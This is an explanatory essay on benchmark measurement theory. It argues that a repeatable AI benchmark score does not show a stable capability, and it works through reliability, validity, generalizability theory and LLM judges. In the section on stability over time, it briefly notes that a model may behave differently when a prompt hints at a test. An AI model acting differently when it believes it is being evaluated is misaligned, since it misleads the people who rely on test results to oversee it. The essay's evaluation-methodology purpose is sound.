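# Why test-retest reliability of a benchmark score does not establish that it measures a stable capability

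## From a repeatable score to a claim about the model

Test-retest reliability is the consistency of scores when the same test-takers take the same test more than once. The idea comes from psychology and education, where researchers give a group of people a questionnaire or exam twice, some time apart, and correlate the two sets of scores. AI evaluators do something similar with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. They run a benchmark several times to see how much a model's score varies.

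Suppose a language model takes a 500-question reasoning benchmark five times and gets 399, 402, 400, 398 and 401 questions right. Its scores lie between 79.6% and 80.4%, with an average of 80%. Its developer then announces that the model has a stable reasoning capability. The five scores support some claims about the model, but they are far from enough to support this one, and another fifty runs would not be enough either.

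Arguments of this form are common. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a University of Oxford thesis, gives an everyday example in which people see a language model do well on a mathematics benchmark and conclude that it has a general ability to reason mathematically. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) considers such attributions risky because people understand a word like "reasoning" as they would if it described a person, so they expect the model to do well at many other things and to have related abilities.

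### The terms

Before anyone can run a benchmark, they have to settle how to word the prompts, which settings and tools to give the model, and how to mark its answers. Everything that the evaluator holds fixed in this way is the protocol. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, also counts the choice of questions as part of it. The 80% in the example therefore belongs to a model and a protocol together. (Usage varies here. The guidance calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation", where many researchers say "benchmark".)

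A construct is the attribute that evaluators want a score to reflect, such as mathematical reasoning. Evaluators cannot observe it directly. They observe which answers are right and which are wrong, and use the construct to partly explain those results.

A capability is what a model can do across a range of tasks and conditions, not just what it did on one test. A model that continues the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 with 21 has completed one item of one task. In the theory of human abilities that Freiesleben uses as a starting point, reasoning also covers syllogisms and multi-step planning problems, and it is expected to relate to other capabilities such as working memory. A model can also do worse on a test than it is able to, for instance because the prompt suits it badly. Elicitation is evaluators' term for the prompting, tools, training or effort that bring out a model's best performance.

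Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define reliability as the consistency of scores over replications of a measurement procedure. They stress that no definition of a replication is correct for every purpose. The investigator decides what may change between replications, and should base that decision on what they want to conclude. Numerically, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error, for a given population of test-takers and a given protocol. Test-retest reliability estimates this share from the correlation between two administrations of the same test. The five runs in the example show only how widely one model's score varies. They do not give a test-retest reliability, because a correlation needs scores from several models.

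Random error raises a score on some runs and lowers it on others. Systematic error is an influence that is unrelated to the construct and recurs on every run, such as a mistake in the answer key. Averaging over many runs removes the random error but leaves the systematic error unchanged. Measurement theorists call the average score a test-taker would get over endless repeats of one protocol the true score. The name is misleading because a true score can contain any amount of systematic error, and Lee and Harris reject the view that it is the very thing the test was built to assess.

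Validity is how well evidence and theory support a stated interpretation of a score. Calling a benchmark valid therefore makes little sense without specifying the interpretation. The same five scores may support the statement "this model answers about four in five of these questions correctly" very well and the statement "this model reasons well" hardly at all. Evaluators have few settled rules for inferring the second statement from the first. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in its January 2026 notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices to support the validity and reproducibility of AI evaluations were only beginning to emerge.

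### A repeatable measure of the wrong thing

The textbook chapter *Reliability and Validity of Measurement* describes a hypothetical researcher who believes that people with longer index fingers have higher self-esteem, and so measures self-esteem with a ruler. Adults' fingers do not change length from one week to the next, so measurements taken a week apart would agree almost perfectly but provide no information about anyone's self-esteem.

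The same chapter gives a retest correlation of 0.95 for a real self-esteem questionnaire that a group of students filled in twice, a week apart. Psychologists generally regard 0.80 as good. The retest correlation for finger length would be even closer to 1, so a researcher who chose between the questionnaire and the ruler on retest reliability alone would choose the ruler.

Measuring the wrong thing is a worse fault than measuring the right thing inaccurately. *Reliability*, a chapter from a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, uses the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. It still measures temperature, because it ranks rooms correctly from cold to warm, and subtracting two degrees corrects every reading. If someone used finger length to measure self-esteem, no such correction would make the readings a measure of self-esteem. Yet both instruments give the same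 reading every time, so repeating the measurement cannot show which of the two faults an instrument has, or whether it has any.

A program that stores the answers to 400 of the 500 questions in the example benchmark, and leaves the rest blank, scores exactly 80% on every run. The program cannot reason, yet its score is more repeatable than the language model's, which moved by a few questions.

Reliability still matters. If a model scored 80% on Monday, 55% on Tuesday and 71% on Wednesday under the same protocol, no single score would be a sound basis for a claim about the model. The developer's score has to be repeatable before it makes sense to ask the harder question of whether it measures a stable capability.

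### The inference in seven steps

In educational testing, *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) proposed letting the details of a test score's interpretation determine what kinds of evidence to collect. For the developer's claim, that means writing out every assumption needed to get from the five scores to a "stable reasoning capability".

1. The score repeats: the model gets about 80% each time it takes the benchmark under the same protocol.
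2. So random error is small.
3. So the score would repeat under other acceptable protocols.
4. So what repeats is not an artefact, meaning the product of some influence that has nothing to do with reasoning.
5. So the differences between models on this benchmark reflect one attribute.
6. So that attribute is the named capability, reasoning.
7. So the model keeps this capability over time and outside the test.

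A retest lets the evaluator observe step 1 directly and is relevant to step 2, but it leaves the other five steps open. Each "so" in the list introduces a new claim in the developer's argument, which can be false even if everything above it is true.

The conclusion can be doubtful even if each step is convincing, because the chain is long. Suppose a reader accepts step 1 and thinks each of the remaining six steps is 90% likely, given that the ones before it hold. The probability that the whole chain holds is then 0.9^6, or about 53%.

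Not every user of a benchmark needs all seven steps. An engineer who wants to know whether a software update broke something may only need the score to repeat under one protocol, and can stop at step 2. A company that wants a model for questions much like those in the benchmark, but with its own prompts, has to reach step 3 and should also consider step 4. It may not care whether what the model does counts as "reasoning". The developer in the example described the model using both "reasoning" and "stable", so that claim requires all seven steps.

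### What each step needs

The five scores have a standard deviation of about 1.6 questions, or 0.3 percentage points. A model that gave fixed answers to 490 of the questions and had an even chance of answering each of the other ten correctly would produce the same spread, so there is little noise in these runs. But five runs on one afternoon may share conditions that would differ a month later, and even a model set to choose its most probable answer every time can vary, because the provider's computers process requests in changing batches. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to run several trials per question for this reason. Step 2 requires enough independent repeats to estimate the random error and, if the claim is about reliability proper, repeats from several models.

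Step 3 is about conditions that the evaluator could just as well have fixed differently, such as the wording of the prompt and the choice of questions. The 500 questions are a sample from all the reasoning questions that the benchmark's makers might have written. If they had drawn another 500 at random from a very large pool, the score would typically have changed by about 1.8 percentage points, based on the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500. That is more than five times the scatter in the five runs, and rerunning the same questions could not have revealed it. Support for step 3 comes from scores under protocols that deliberately vary the prompts, questions and methods of marking.

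A score can stay the same through many such changes and still be an artefact. If the model saw the questions and their answers during training, it may keep answering them correctly however the evaluator words the instructions. New questions would expose that problem, so a good test of step 3 can also help with step 4, but not always. If the benchmark's writers tend to make the correct option the longest, their next 500 questions will probably have the same flaw, and a model that picks the longest option will do well on those too. Step 4 needs experiments that remove one suspected influence, leave the reasoning problem unchanged, and check whether the score falls.

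Step 5 concerns many models rather than one. Suppose the benchmark has 250 arithmetic questions and 250 logic puzzles. One model gets 240 arithmetic questions and 160 puzzles right, while another gets 160 arithmetic questions and 240 puzzles right. Both score 80%, possibly on every run, even though they have opposite strengths. A single number describes these models poorly because their equal scores don't reflect equal amounts of any one capability. Evidence on whether a single score is adequate comes from the factor structure, the pattern of correlations among questions or tests across many models.

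Even if that pattern does point to a single attribute, it does not show which attribute it is. Models that do well on reasoning questions may also know more facts or follow instructions more closely, and the benchmark might be measuring any of these. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies the theory of test validity to machine learning, argues that the more abstract an inference from a score is, the stronger the conditions it has to meet. Claiming that a model "reasons" goes much further beyond what an evaluator can observe than claiming that it "answers graduate-level science questions." To defend step 6, evaluators have to show that the scores relate to other measures in the way that a theory of reasoning predicts. Philosophers of science call such a web of expected relations a nomological network.

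Step 7 uses "stable" in a second sense. The five runs were stable in that the score hardly changed between them, but a stable capability is one the model still has next month, in ordinary use, when a user words the problem badly and there are no answer options to choose from. By then, the model offered under the same name may have changed, since providers can alter how they run it. A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, and such hints are unlikely outside testing. Test results have external validity when they carry over to real conditions. To support step 7, evaluators need to test the model again at later dates and check whether the benchmark score predicts its performance on real work.

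## What a test-retest correlation estimates

Classical test theory, the source of the usual formula for reliability, began by borrowing an idea from astronomy. An astronomer who measures a planet's position many times gets slightly different readings and takes their average as the best estimate. In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed treating examination essays the same way, with the average judgement of competent critics as the essay's true mark and each critic's departure from it as an error. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick gave the theory its standard form in a 1968 textbook.

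### The derivation

The theory splits an observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The error, E, is the score on a particular occasion minus T. Because T is the test-taker's average score over endless repeats, E averages to zero by definition.

Suppose evaluators run a benchmark twice on a group of models and get the scores X₁ = T + E₁ and X₂ = T + E₂. Variance, the square of the standard deviation (SD), measures how widely a quantity spreads across the models. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance of the two sets of scores has four parts:

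Cov(X₁, X₂) = Var(T) + Cov(T, E₂) + Cov(E₁, T) + Cov(E₁, E₂)

If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, the last three parts are zero and only Var(T) remains. A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. If the errors spread equally widely on both occasions, that product is simply Var(X), and the result is

retest correlation = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

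Evaluators cannot observe the true score T or the random error E separately, but they can compute the correlation between two sets of scores. The derivation lets them use that correlation to estimate the share of the variation in scores that is not random error.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The derivation uses the same true score T on both occasions. If providers update some of the models between the two runs, the true scores move by different amounts and the correlation usually falls. Evaluators cannot tell from the correlation alone whether the scores were noisy or the models changed. If every model gained exactly five points, however, the correlation would be the same as if none had, because it depends on the order and spacing of the models' scores and not on their level.

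The errors also have to be unrelated to the true scores. This follows from the definition of T as a long-run average, so it fails only when T is taken to be the capability itself. For example, suppose a model either can or cannot do a task, which is scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. Models that can do it succeed on 80% of runs, and models that cannot do it succeed by luck on 30%. Their true scores are 0.8 and 0.3, while their capabilities are 1 and 0. Measured from the capability, the average error is −0.2 for the first group and +0.3 for the second. These errors depend on the capability, so the derivation no longer works.

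Errors on one occasion must be unrelated to errors on the other, which is hard to achieve with people because they remember their first answers. Lord and Novick avoided this problem with a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, in which a Mr Brown says whether he favours the United Nations, has his brain washed, and answers again, many times over. A language model comes closer to this than any person because it can start each run with no trace of the last. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats independent runs with the same prompt and settings as the computational counterpart of a retest. It lists random sampling, small discrepancies in computer arithmetic and unannounced updates among the things that can make runs differ, in place of a person's mood or fatigue.

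Two runs can share errors. If a faulty server cuts off long answers for an afternoon, it may lower the same models' scores on every run that afternoon. Suppose true scores have a variance of 60 and errors a variance of 40, so reliability is 0.60. If half of the error variance is shared by both runs, the covariance between runs rises to 80 and the retest correlation to 0.80.

Unequal error variances cause a milder problem. Suppose true scores have a variance of 80 and a single run adds an error variance of 20. Averaging over ten runs reduces the error variance to 2. Correlating single-run scores with ten-run averages then gives 80 / √(100 × 82), or 0.88. The single-run scores have a reliability of 0.80 and the averages have a reliability of 0.98, so the correlation doesn't match either.

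Even if every assumption holds, the correlation is still an estimate from a limited number of models. With 20 models and a true reliability of 0.80, about 95% of studies would find a correlation between 0.55 and 0.92, if scores are roughly normally distributed.

### What the true score contains

Because T is an average over repeats, it includes every influence that is present in all of them. *Classical Test Theory*, a chapter of an online course book, gives the example of a question that puts one group at the same disadvantage every time they take the test. That disadvantage lowers the group's true scores without adding to the random error, so a retest would not reveal it.

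A true score also belongs to a particular procedure. *Parallel universes and parallel measures* (2010) quotes the 1999 edition of the American standards for educational and psychological testing, which refers to a person's true score for the test or measurement procedure. A model that takes the same questions once as multiple choice and once with open answers therefore has two true scores, which may be far apart, and neither is more true than the other in the theory's sense.

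Whether an error is random or systematic depends on what the evaluator keeps the same across runs. If a model does poorly with one prompt wording, the effect is systematic as long as every run uses that wording. If the evaluator draws a new wording for each run, the same effect becomes random error and lowers the retest correlation.

### A score with four components

Suppose the differences between models' scores on a reasoning benchmark come from four unrelated sources. Reasoning ability accounts for 30 of the 100 units of variance, skill with the answer format for 25, familiarity with questions that leaked into the training data for 35, and random error for 10.

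Only the random error differs between runs, so Var(T) is 30 + 25 + 35 = 90, and the reliability is 90 / 100 = 0.90. Most psychologists would be pleased with that figure. The correlation between the score and the capability is much lower. Their covariance is 30, because capability is the only thing they have in common, and dividing by the two standard deviations gives

30 / (√100 × √30) = √0.30 ≈ 0.55

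The square of this correlation is 0.30, so reasoning accounts for less than a third of the differences between the models' scores.

The retest shows only that the recurring components add up to 90 units. The correlation would be 0.90 whether reasoning contributed all 90 or none. The table shows how reliability and the correlation with capability change when evaluators remove different components, assuming the others stay the same.

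| Version of the benchmark | Reasoning | Answer format | Leaked items | Random error | Reliability | Correlation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one run | 30 | 25 | 35 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Original, average of ten runs | 30 | 25 | 35 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| No leaked items | 30 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| No leaked items or format effects | 30 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
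| Format and leaked items only | 0 | 25 | 35 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Running the original benchmark ten times raises its retest reliability almost to 1 but barely improves it as a measure of reasoning. Replacing the leaked questions improves the measure far more, but lowers its reliability by removing differences between models that recurred on every run. An evaluator who judged these revisions by retest reliability would reject both useful revisions.

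In the last row, the limiting case, scores depend entirely on format skill and leaked questions, and there is no random error. Reliability is 1, while validity, in the narrow sense of correlation with reasoning, is 0. The derivation allows this combination because it includes no term for the capability.

The components of a real score are probably correlated, since larger models may both reason better and remember more of their training data. If reasoning and familiarity with the leaked items were correlated at 0.5, the original score would correlate 0.73 with reasoning, and its reliability would be 0.92. But part of that 0.73 would come from familiarity with the leaked items, and it would disappear among models whose developers had removed the questions from the training data.

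### A ceiling without a floor

Reliability does limit validity in one direction. Random error in a measure weakens its correlation with anything else, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. If X is a benchmark score and Y is another measure, such as success at real work, then

correlation of X and Y = correlation of their true scores × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Neither the correlation between true scores nor the reliability of Y can be greater than 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the reliability of X. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, illustrates this with a personality inventory whose retest reliability is 0.40. Even if the other measure has no random error, the highest expected correlation is √0.40, or about 0.63. If the other measure has a reliability of 0.70, the limit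 falls to 0.53.

This limit applies to the noisy score, and evaluators can raise it by averaging several runs. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k equivalent measurements as kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the reliability of one measurement. If a single run has a reliability of 0.40, the average of ten runs has a reliability of 0.87, which raises the limit from 0.63 to 0.93.

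Reliability limits how strong an observed correlation can be but guarantees no minimum strength, because the correlation between the true scores can be anything from −1 to 1 however reliable the measures are. In the four-component example, the reliability of 0.90 sets a ceiling of 0.95, its square root. The true score correlates only 0.58 with reasoning because it also contains format skill and leaked items, so the observed correlation is 0.58 × 0.95, or 0.55. Removing all the random error would raise it only to 0.58.

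Lin also repeats a maxim of psychological testing, "No measure can be more valid than it is reliable". Lin's example shows that this is wrong if it compares the two coefficients, because a measure with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate at 0.63 with another measure. The maxim is correct if "valid" refers to the share of variance that the two measures have in common, which is the square of their correlation (0.63² ≈ 0.40).

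### The same noise among different models

Reliability is the ratio of true-score variance to total variance, so it depends on how much the models differ as well as on how noisy their scores are. Suppose random error has a standard deviation of 2 points for every model. If true scores in a broad group of models have a standard deviation of 10 points, reliability is 100 / (100 + 4), or 0.96. If true scores among frontier models have a standard deviation of only 2 points, reliability is 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.50, even though the benchmark, protocol and noise are the same.

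A developer could report the 0.96 and use the benchmark to rank frontier models, for which the relevant figure is 0.50. Evaluators can guard against this by also giving the standard error of measurement, which is the typical size of the random error in points:

standard error of measurement = SD of observed scores × √(1 − reliability)

The standard error of measurement is 2 points in both groups. The difference between two models' scores therefore has a standard error of 2 × √2, or 2.8 points, so noise alone will often produce gaps of several points. A gap has to exceed about 5.5 points before noise becomes an unlikely explanation, and few pairs of frontier models in this example are that far apart. The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) likewise emphasises reporting measurement error on the score scale that people use to make decisions.

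*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, uses the language model GPT-4o mini to judge some of the answers. The judge scored 200 instances per task ten times, and the 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide. These widths are a small fraction of the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. *MÖVE* therefore recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers.

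A reliability coefficient can depend more on how much the things being measured vary than on how accurately they are measured. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated an AI judge that checked short answers against a list of ten points and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. Zhu treated the answers as test-takers and calculated KR-20, which estimates reliability from a single sitting using how well the items agree with one another. KR-20 is not a retest correlation, but it also depends on the spread of true scores. With the judge's error rate fixed, the average KR-20 rose from 0.01 when the answers varied least in underlying quality to 0.68 when they varied most. A judge that made twice as many errors as another could get practically the same coefficient if it marked a more varied set of answers.

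Zhu also had a real model, Claude Haiku 4.5, mark 180 answers for which the correct verdicts were known. KR-20 was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A value of 0.52 is therefore not evidence of a mediocre judge, since a perfect judge would get almost the same value on these answers. Zhu objects on similar grounds to Choi and colleagues, who took a reliability below 0.7 as evidence that a model lacks the basic capability to serve as a judge. Whether a model reaches that threshold depends partly on how varied the answers are.

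### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the models of interest get nearly everything right. The Stanford chapter *Reliability* gives a formula for reliability at a particular level of ability:

reliability = 1 − 1 / (I × σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of ability among the models, and I is the test information, the sum of P(1 − P) over all the questions, where P is the chance of a correct answer. Suppose a test has 100 equally hard questions and σ² is 1 on the formula's scale. For models with an even chance on each question, I is 25 and the reliability is 0.96. For models that get 90% right, the reliability is still 0.89. For models that get 99% right, I is about 1 and the reliability is practically zero. A single coefficient for strong and weak models together can stay high and hide this drop.

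Scores become steadier as they approach 100%. If each answer on a 100-question benchmark is independently right or wrong by chance, the number of correct answers varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 when the expected score is 50%, 3 at 90% and 1 at 99%. A developer who tests a model family as it improves will therefore find its scores more repeatable while the benchmark becomes useless for comparing the best models. If every model scores 100% on both occasions, the scores have no variance and the retest correlation is undefined.

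Lin similarly argues that a language model's consistent scores on a personality inventory may reflect the limits of the inventory rather than any property of the model. Lin compares the inventory to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which stays at the top of its scale and gives little idea of how hot the water is.

### One model tested alone

A single model has no test-retest reliability because its true score under one protocol is constant. Var(T) is therefore zero, and all the variation between runs is error. The formula gives a reliability of zero whether the model's scores vary a little or a lot, and if every run produces the same score, it gives zero divided by zero.

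Repeated runs of one model provide an estimate of its standard error of measurement, which was about 0.3 percentage points in the 500-question example. Converting this into a reliability requires assuming that other models are about as steady and knowing how widely their true scores vary. The reliability is above 0.99 if those scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 0.50 if the developer just wants to compare the model with close rivals whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

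### Can there be validity without reliability?

The attenuation formula supports the claim that a score must be reliable to be valid, because a score with zero reliability is not expected to correlate with anything.

A reliability coefficient can be zero even when the scores are accurate. Suppose ten models all have a true score of 90% on a set of arithmetic questions, with a standard error of measurement of 2 points. The variance of the true scores, Var(T), is zero, so the retest correlation will be close to zero. Each score is still good evidence that the model answers about nine in ten of these questions correctly. The low coefficient means only that the scores cannot be used to rank the models.

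In a 1994 article, the education researcher Pamela Moss challenged the maxim more broadly by asking whether there can be validity without reliability. She was concerned with assessments such as portfolios of a student's work. Conventional reliability requires several readers to judge each portfolio independently and give it similar marks. A richer portfolio gives readers more evidence but also more to disagree about, so requiring agreement can lead schools to use simpler tasks that reveal less. Moss argued that readers who know the context could instead discuss their disagreements and reach a well-founded interpretation, much as a hiring committee does.

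Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, argued that whether there can be validity without reliability depends on what "reliability" means. If it means only particular coefficients, such as KR-20 or the correlation between raters, validity is possible without it, because these coefficients do not suit every problem. If it means that the evidence is credible enough for the intended inference, validity requires it. Someone who accepts misleading or unrepresentative observations without question may reach a correct conclusion by luck, but Mislevy would not call that conclusion valid. Li (2003), in *The Resolution of Some Paradoxes Related to Reliability and Validity*, also blamed inconsistent definitions for needless controversy, and proposed settling on a concept of reliability that does not depend on any particular statistical model.

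The maxim is more defensible when reliability is taken in Mislevy's broad sense, but a retest cannot establish that kind of reliability. The program that stored 400 answers gets the same score every time, yet the score is not credible evidence of reasoning.

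## What counts as repeating a test on an AI model

The five runs in the opening example all used the same prompt, questions and marking. Step 3 of the developer's argument is that the score would also have been about 80% if the evaluator had made other, equally acceptable choices. Testing this requires repeating the benchmark with something changed, and different changes reveal different kinds of variation.

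| What the evaluator changes | What can make the score move |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Rounding in the computers' arithmetic |
| The random seed | Chance in the model's choice of words |
| The wording of the prompt | Sensitivity to phrasing and layout |
| The questions | Which questions the writers happened to include |
| The judge | Disagreement between judges about the same answer |
| The software around the model | Differences in tools and standing instructions |

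Of these, only the plain rerun corresponds to a retest. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* treats reworded prompts as parallel forms, which are different versions of a test that should give equivalent scores.

A model can be consistent in one of these ways and not in another. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares models' answers to personality questionnaires with people's. A model called Scout gave the same answer to a repeated question about 93% of the time, while people did so about 73% of the time. Yet Scout also contradicted itself on opposing statements about 21% of the time, more often than people did. (Such answers need not be illogical, since someone can be outgoing with friends and shy at work.)

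### Temperature zero

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoder picks one. The decoder always picks the most likely token when the temperature setting is zero, but at higher temperatures it picks at random, favoring more likely tokens. The random picks come from a number generator that starts from a seed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the same seed gives the same output if the model, its input, the decoder and the numerical details of the computation also stay the same.

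Evaluators who want a repeatable score often set the temperature to zero. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this hides a model's uncertainty without removing it. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions with two options each, and the model gives the correct option a probability of 55% on half of them and 45% on the other half. At temperature zero, it gets the first half right and the second half wrong on every run, so it always scores 50. If it picks options according to their probabilities, its score still averages 50, but with a standard deviation of 5, and about half of its answers change from one run to the next. The model is close to guessing in both cases, but the runs at temperature zero don't reveal this.

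Outputs can differ even at temperature zero because computers round numbers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in a 16-bit number format common in AI, where the total depends on which two numbers are added first. Running a language model involves a huge number of such sums, and the order of addition depends partly on how many requests the computer processes together. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

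In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same texts through a small model, first alone and then in a batch of 32. The most likely next token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%, and only where the top two tokens were nearly tied. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing. Batching therefore caused the differences, but they look random to a customer who cannot see how many other people are using the service. The developer Simon Willison quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, which considers this varying load the main reason that online models give inconsistent outputs.

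Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that the effect could disappear at some text lengths. One model's results did not depend on the batch when texts were 512 tokens long, but at 384 tokens some batch sizes changed the numbers at more than half of the steps. An evaluator who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the model was deterministic.

Small rounding differences matter more when a model reasons at length before answering. Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve combinations, or nearly three problems. On a benchmark of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds much less,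 the variation on the competition problems disappeared.

Yuan and colleagues recommend running a model several times at a temperature above zero and reporting the average with error bars. For a single run at temperature zero, they recommend 32-bit arithmetic, which makes the result easier to reproduce but cannot show what the model would have scored with another prompt.

### Splitting the error into parts

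Classical test theory has a single error term. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (National Academies, 1991) notes that the usual ways of estimating reliability differ in what they count as error. A retest counts changes between occasions, for example, while a comparison of parallel forms also counts differences between the questions. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates several sources of error together.

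The evaluator first decides which test conditions are acceptable. The theory calls each kind of condition, such as prompt wording or judge, a facet, and calls all the acceptable combinations the universe of admissible observations. The evaluator also decides what the scores should distinguish, which for a benchmark is usually the models.

Suppose model A scores 80% with one acceptable prompt and 70% with another, while model B scores 70% with the first and 80% with the second. Their averages are equal, but an evaluator who uses only the first prompt will find A ahead by ten points, however many times they run the benchmark. Statisticians call this an interaction between model and prompt. It differs from a plain prompt effect, which raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount.

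With prompts as the only facet besides runs, a score is the sum of five parts:

score = overall average + model effect + prompt effect + model–prompt interaction + run error

The variance of each effect is a variance component. If evaluators use one prompt and repeat only the runs, the interaction recurs every time, so it counts as part of the true score:

retest reliability = (V_model + V_interaction) / (V_model + V_interaction + V_run)

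If the evaluator wants conclusions that hold for any acceptable prompt, the interaction counts as error. For an average over p prompts with r runs each, the generalizability coefficient is

V_model / (V_model + V_interaction / p + V_run / (p × r))

Extra runs reduce only the last term, while extra prompts reduce both sources of error. The same reasoning applies to judges. If one judge marks every answer, the judge's preferences for some models' answers look like real differences between the models and are just as repeatable.

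The plain prompt effect shifts all scores together, so it leaves the ranking unchanged and does not appear in the coefficient. It does matter to someone who wants to know whether a model really gets 80% right or passes a fixed threshold. For these purposes, the theory has a dependability coefficient, which also counts such shifts as error.

To estimate these components, evaluators have to vary the facets. *CASMA Research Report 51* (2022) states that using a single condition of a facet almost always biases the estimates. Evaluators also need repeated runs, because they cannot separate a real interaction from a lucky answer if each model answers each question only once per prompt. *Reliability* explains this problem in a similar case.

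### A simulated example with three judges

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies the theory to language models that mark texts by learners of English. Kishore simulated the data using chosen variances, so the results show how the method works and are not estimates for any real model.

In the simulation, 120 learners each write a request to a professor for more time. Three models rate the appropriateness of each request from 0 to 5. Each model uses four wordings of the same marking instructions, with five runs per wording, which gives 7,200 ratings in total. The texts take the place of test-takers, and the models act as judges.

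Kishore first checks whether a model given the same wording gives the same marks on every run, which is where most studies stop. Across the twelve combinations of model and wording, the median agreement was 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Every combination looked highly reliable by the usual standards. The table shows the components that affect how the texts rank.

| Source of variation | Variance | If only runs change | If prompts and models may change too |
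|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between texts | 1.089 | Signal | Signal |
| Text–prompt interaction | 0.052 | Signal | Error |
| Text–model interaction | 0.154 | Signal | Error |
| Text–prompt–model interaction | 0.072 | Signal | Error |
| Run-to-run variation | 0.108 | Error | Error |

The components add up to 1.475. If only runs change, the signal is 1.367 and the coefficient is 1.367 / 1.475 = 0.93, the same as the agreement Kishore found between runs. If another acceptable prompt or model could have done the marking, the signal in the same ratings is only 1.089 and the coefficient falls to 0.74.

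Kishore calculates that five runs with one model and one wording would raise the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78. Four ratings per text, from two models using two wordings each, would raise it to 0.88. Getting back to 0.93 would take about three wordings with each of the three models. Lowering the temperature would make the runs agree more closely, but it would not reduce the differences between prompts or between models.

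The coefficient also depends on what the scores are claimed to show. With four wordings and three models doing the marking, it is 0.93 if the three models stand for any capable model that could have marked the texts. If the claim is only about how these three models mark, their consistent disagreements about particular texts count as signal rather than error, and the coefficient rises to 0.98, although the scores are no more accurate.

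Three models are too few to estimate some components well. Kishore's estimate of how much the models differ in overall severity is 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Evaluators can easily write more wordings, but the number of good models is limited.

Kishore also built a fault into the simulated ratings by making the models reward longer texts more than human markers would. The average of the models' marks still correlated at 0.88 with the average of three human markers and met the usual standards for agreement. None of the checks on consistency or agreement revealed the fault. It appeared only when Kishore tested directly whether the gap between the models' marks and the human marks changed with text length. For every extra 9.5 words (one standard deviation), the models' marks rose by 0.23 points relative to the human marks.

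### Judges and questions on real benchmarks

Messing measured such effects on real benchmarks, including AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, which funded the work. Three AI judges decided whether each of 141 responses from four models to 36 AILuminate prompts was safe. The design included five wordings of the judging instructions and eight repeats.

The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and 12.4% from wordings that affected the judges differently. Wording by itself and random variation between repeats each contributed less than 0.5%. An evaluator who reran one judge many times would therefore have measured almost none of the uncertainty. These percentages describe the uncertainty in an average, not the reliability of differences between models, so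 they don't give a generalizability coefficient for AILuminate.

The judges agreed on most responses because 94% were plainly safe, and the disagreements were concentrated among the rest. With only three judges, one unusual judge could have distorted the result, but when Messing left out each judge in turn, the three judge-related shares still made up 68% to 83% of the variance. Three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single pass. The full set of five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the cost of a single pass.

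If evaluators use only one judge, more data can make their confidence intervals less reliable. Messing also studied comparisons between pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The reference value was the average over three judges and five wordings. With one judge and one wording, the 95% confidence intervals contained that value only 78% of the time once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons. This happened because a larger sample narrows the interval around that one judge's average.

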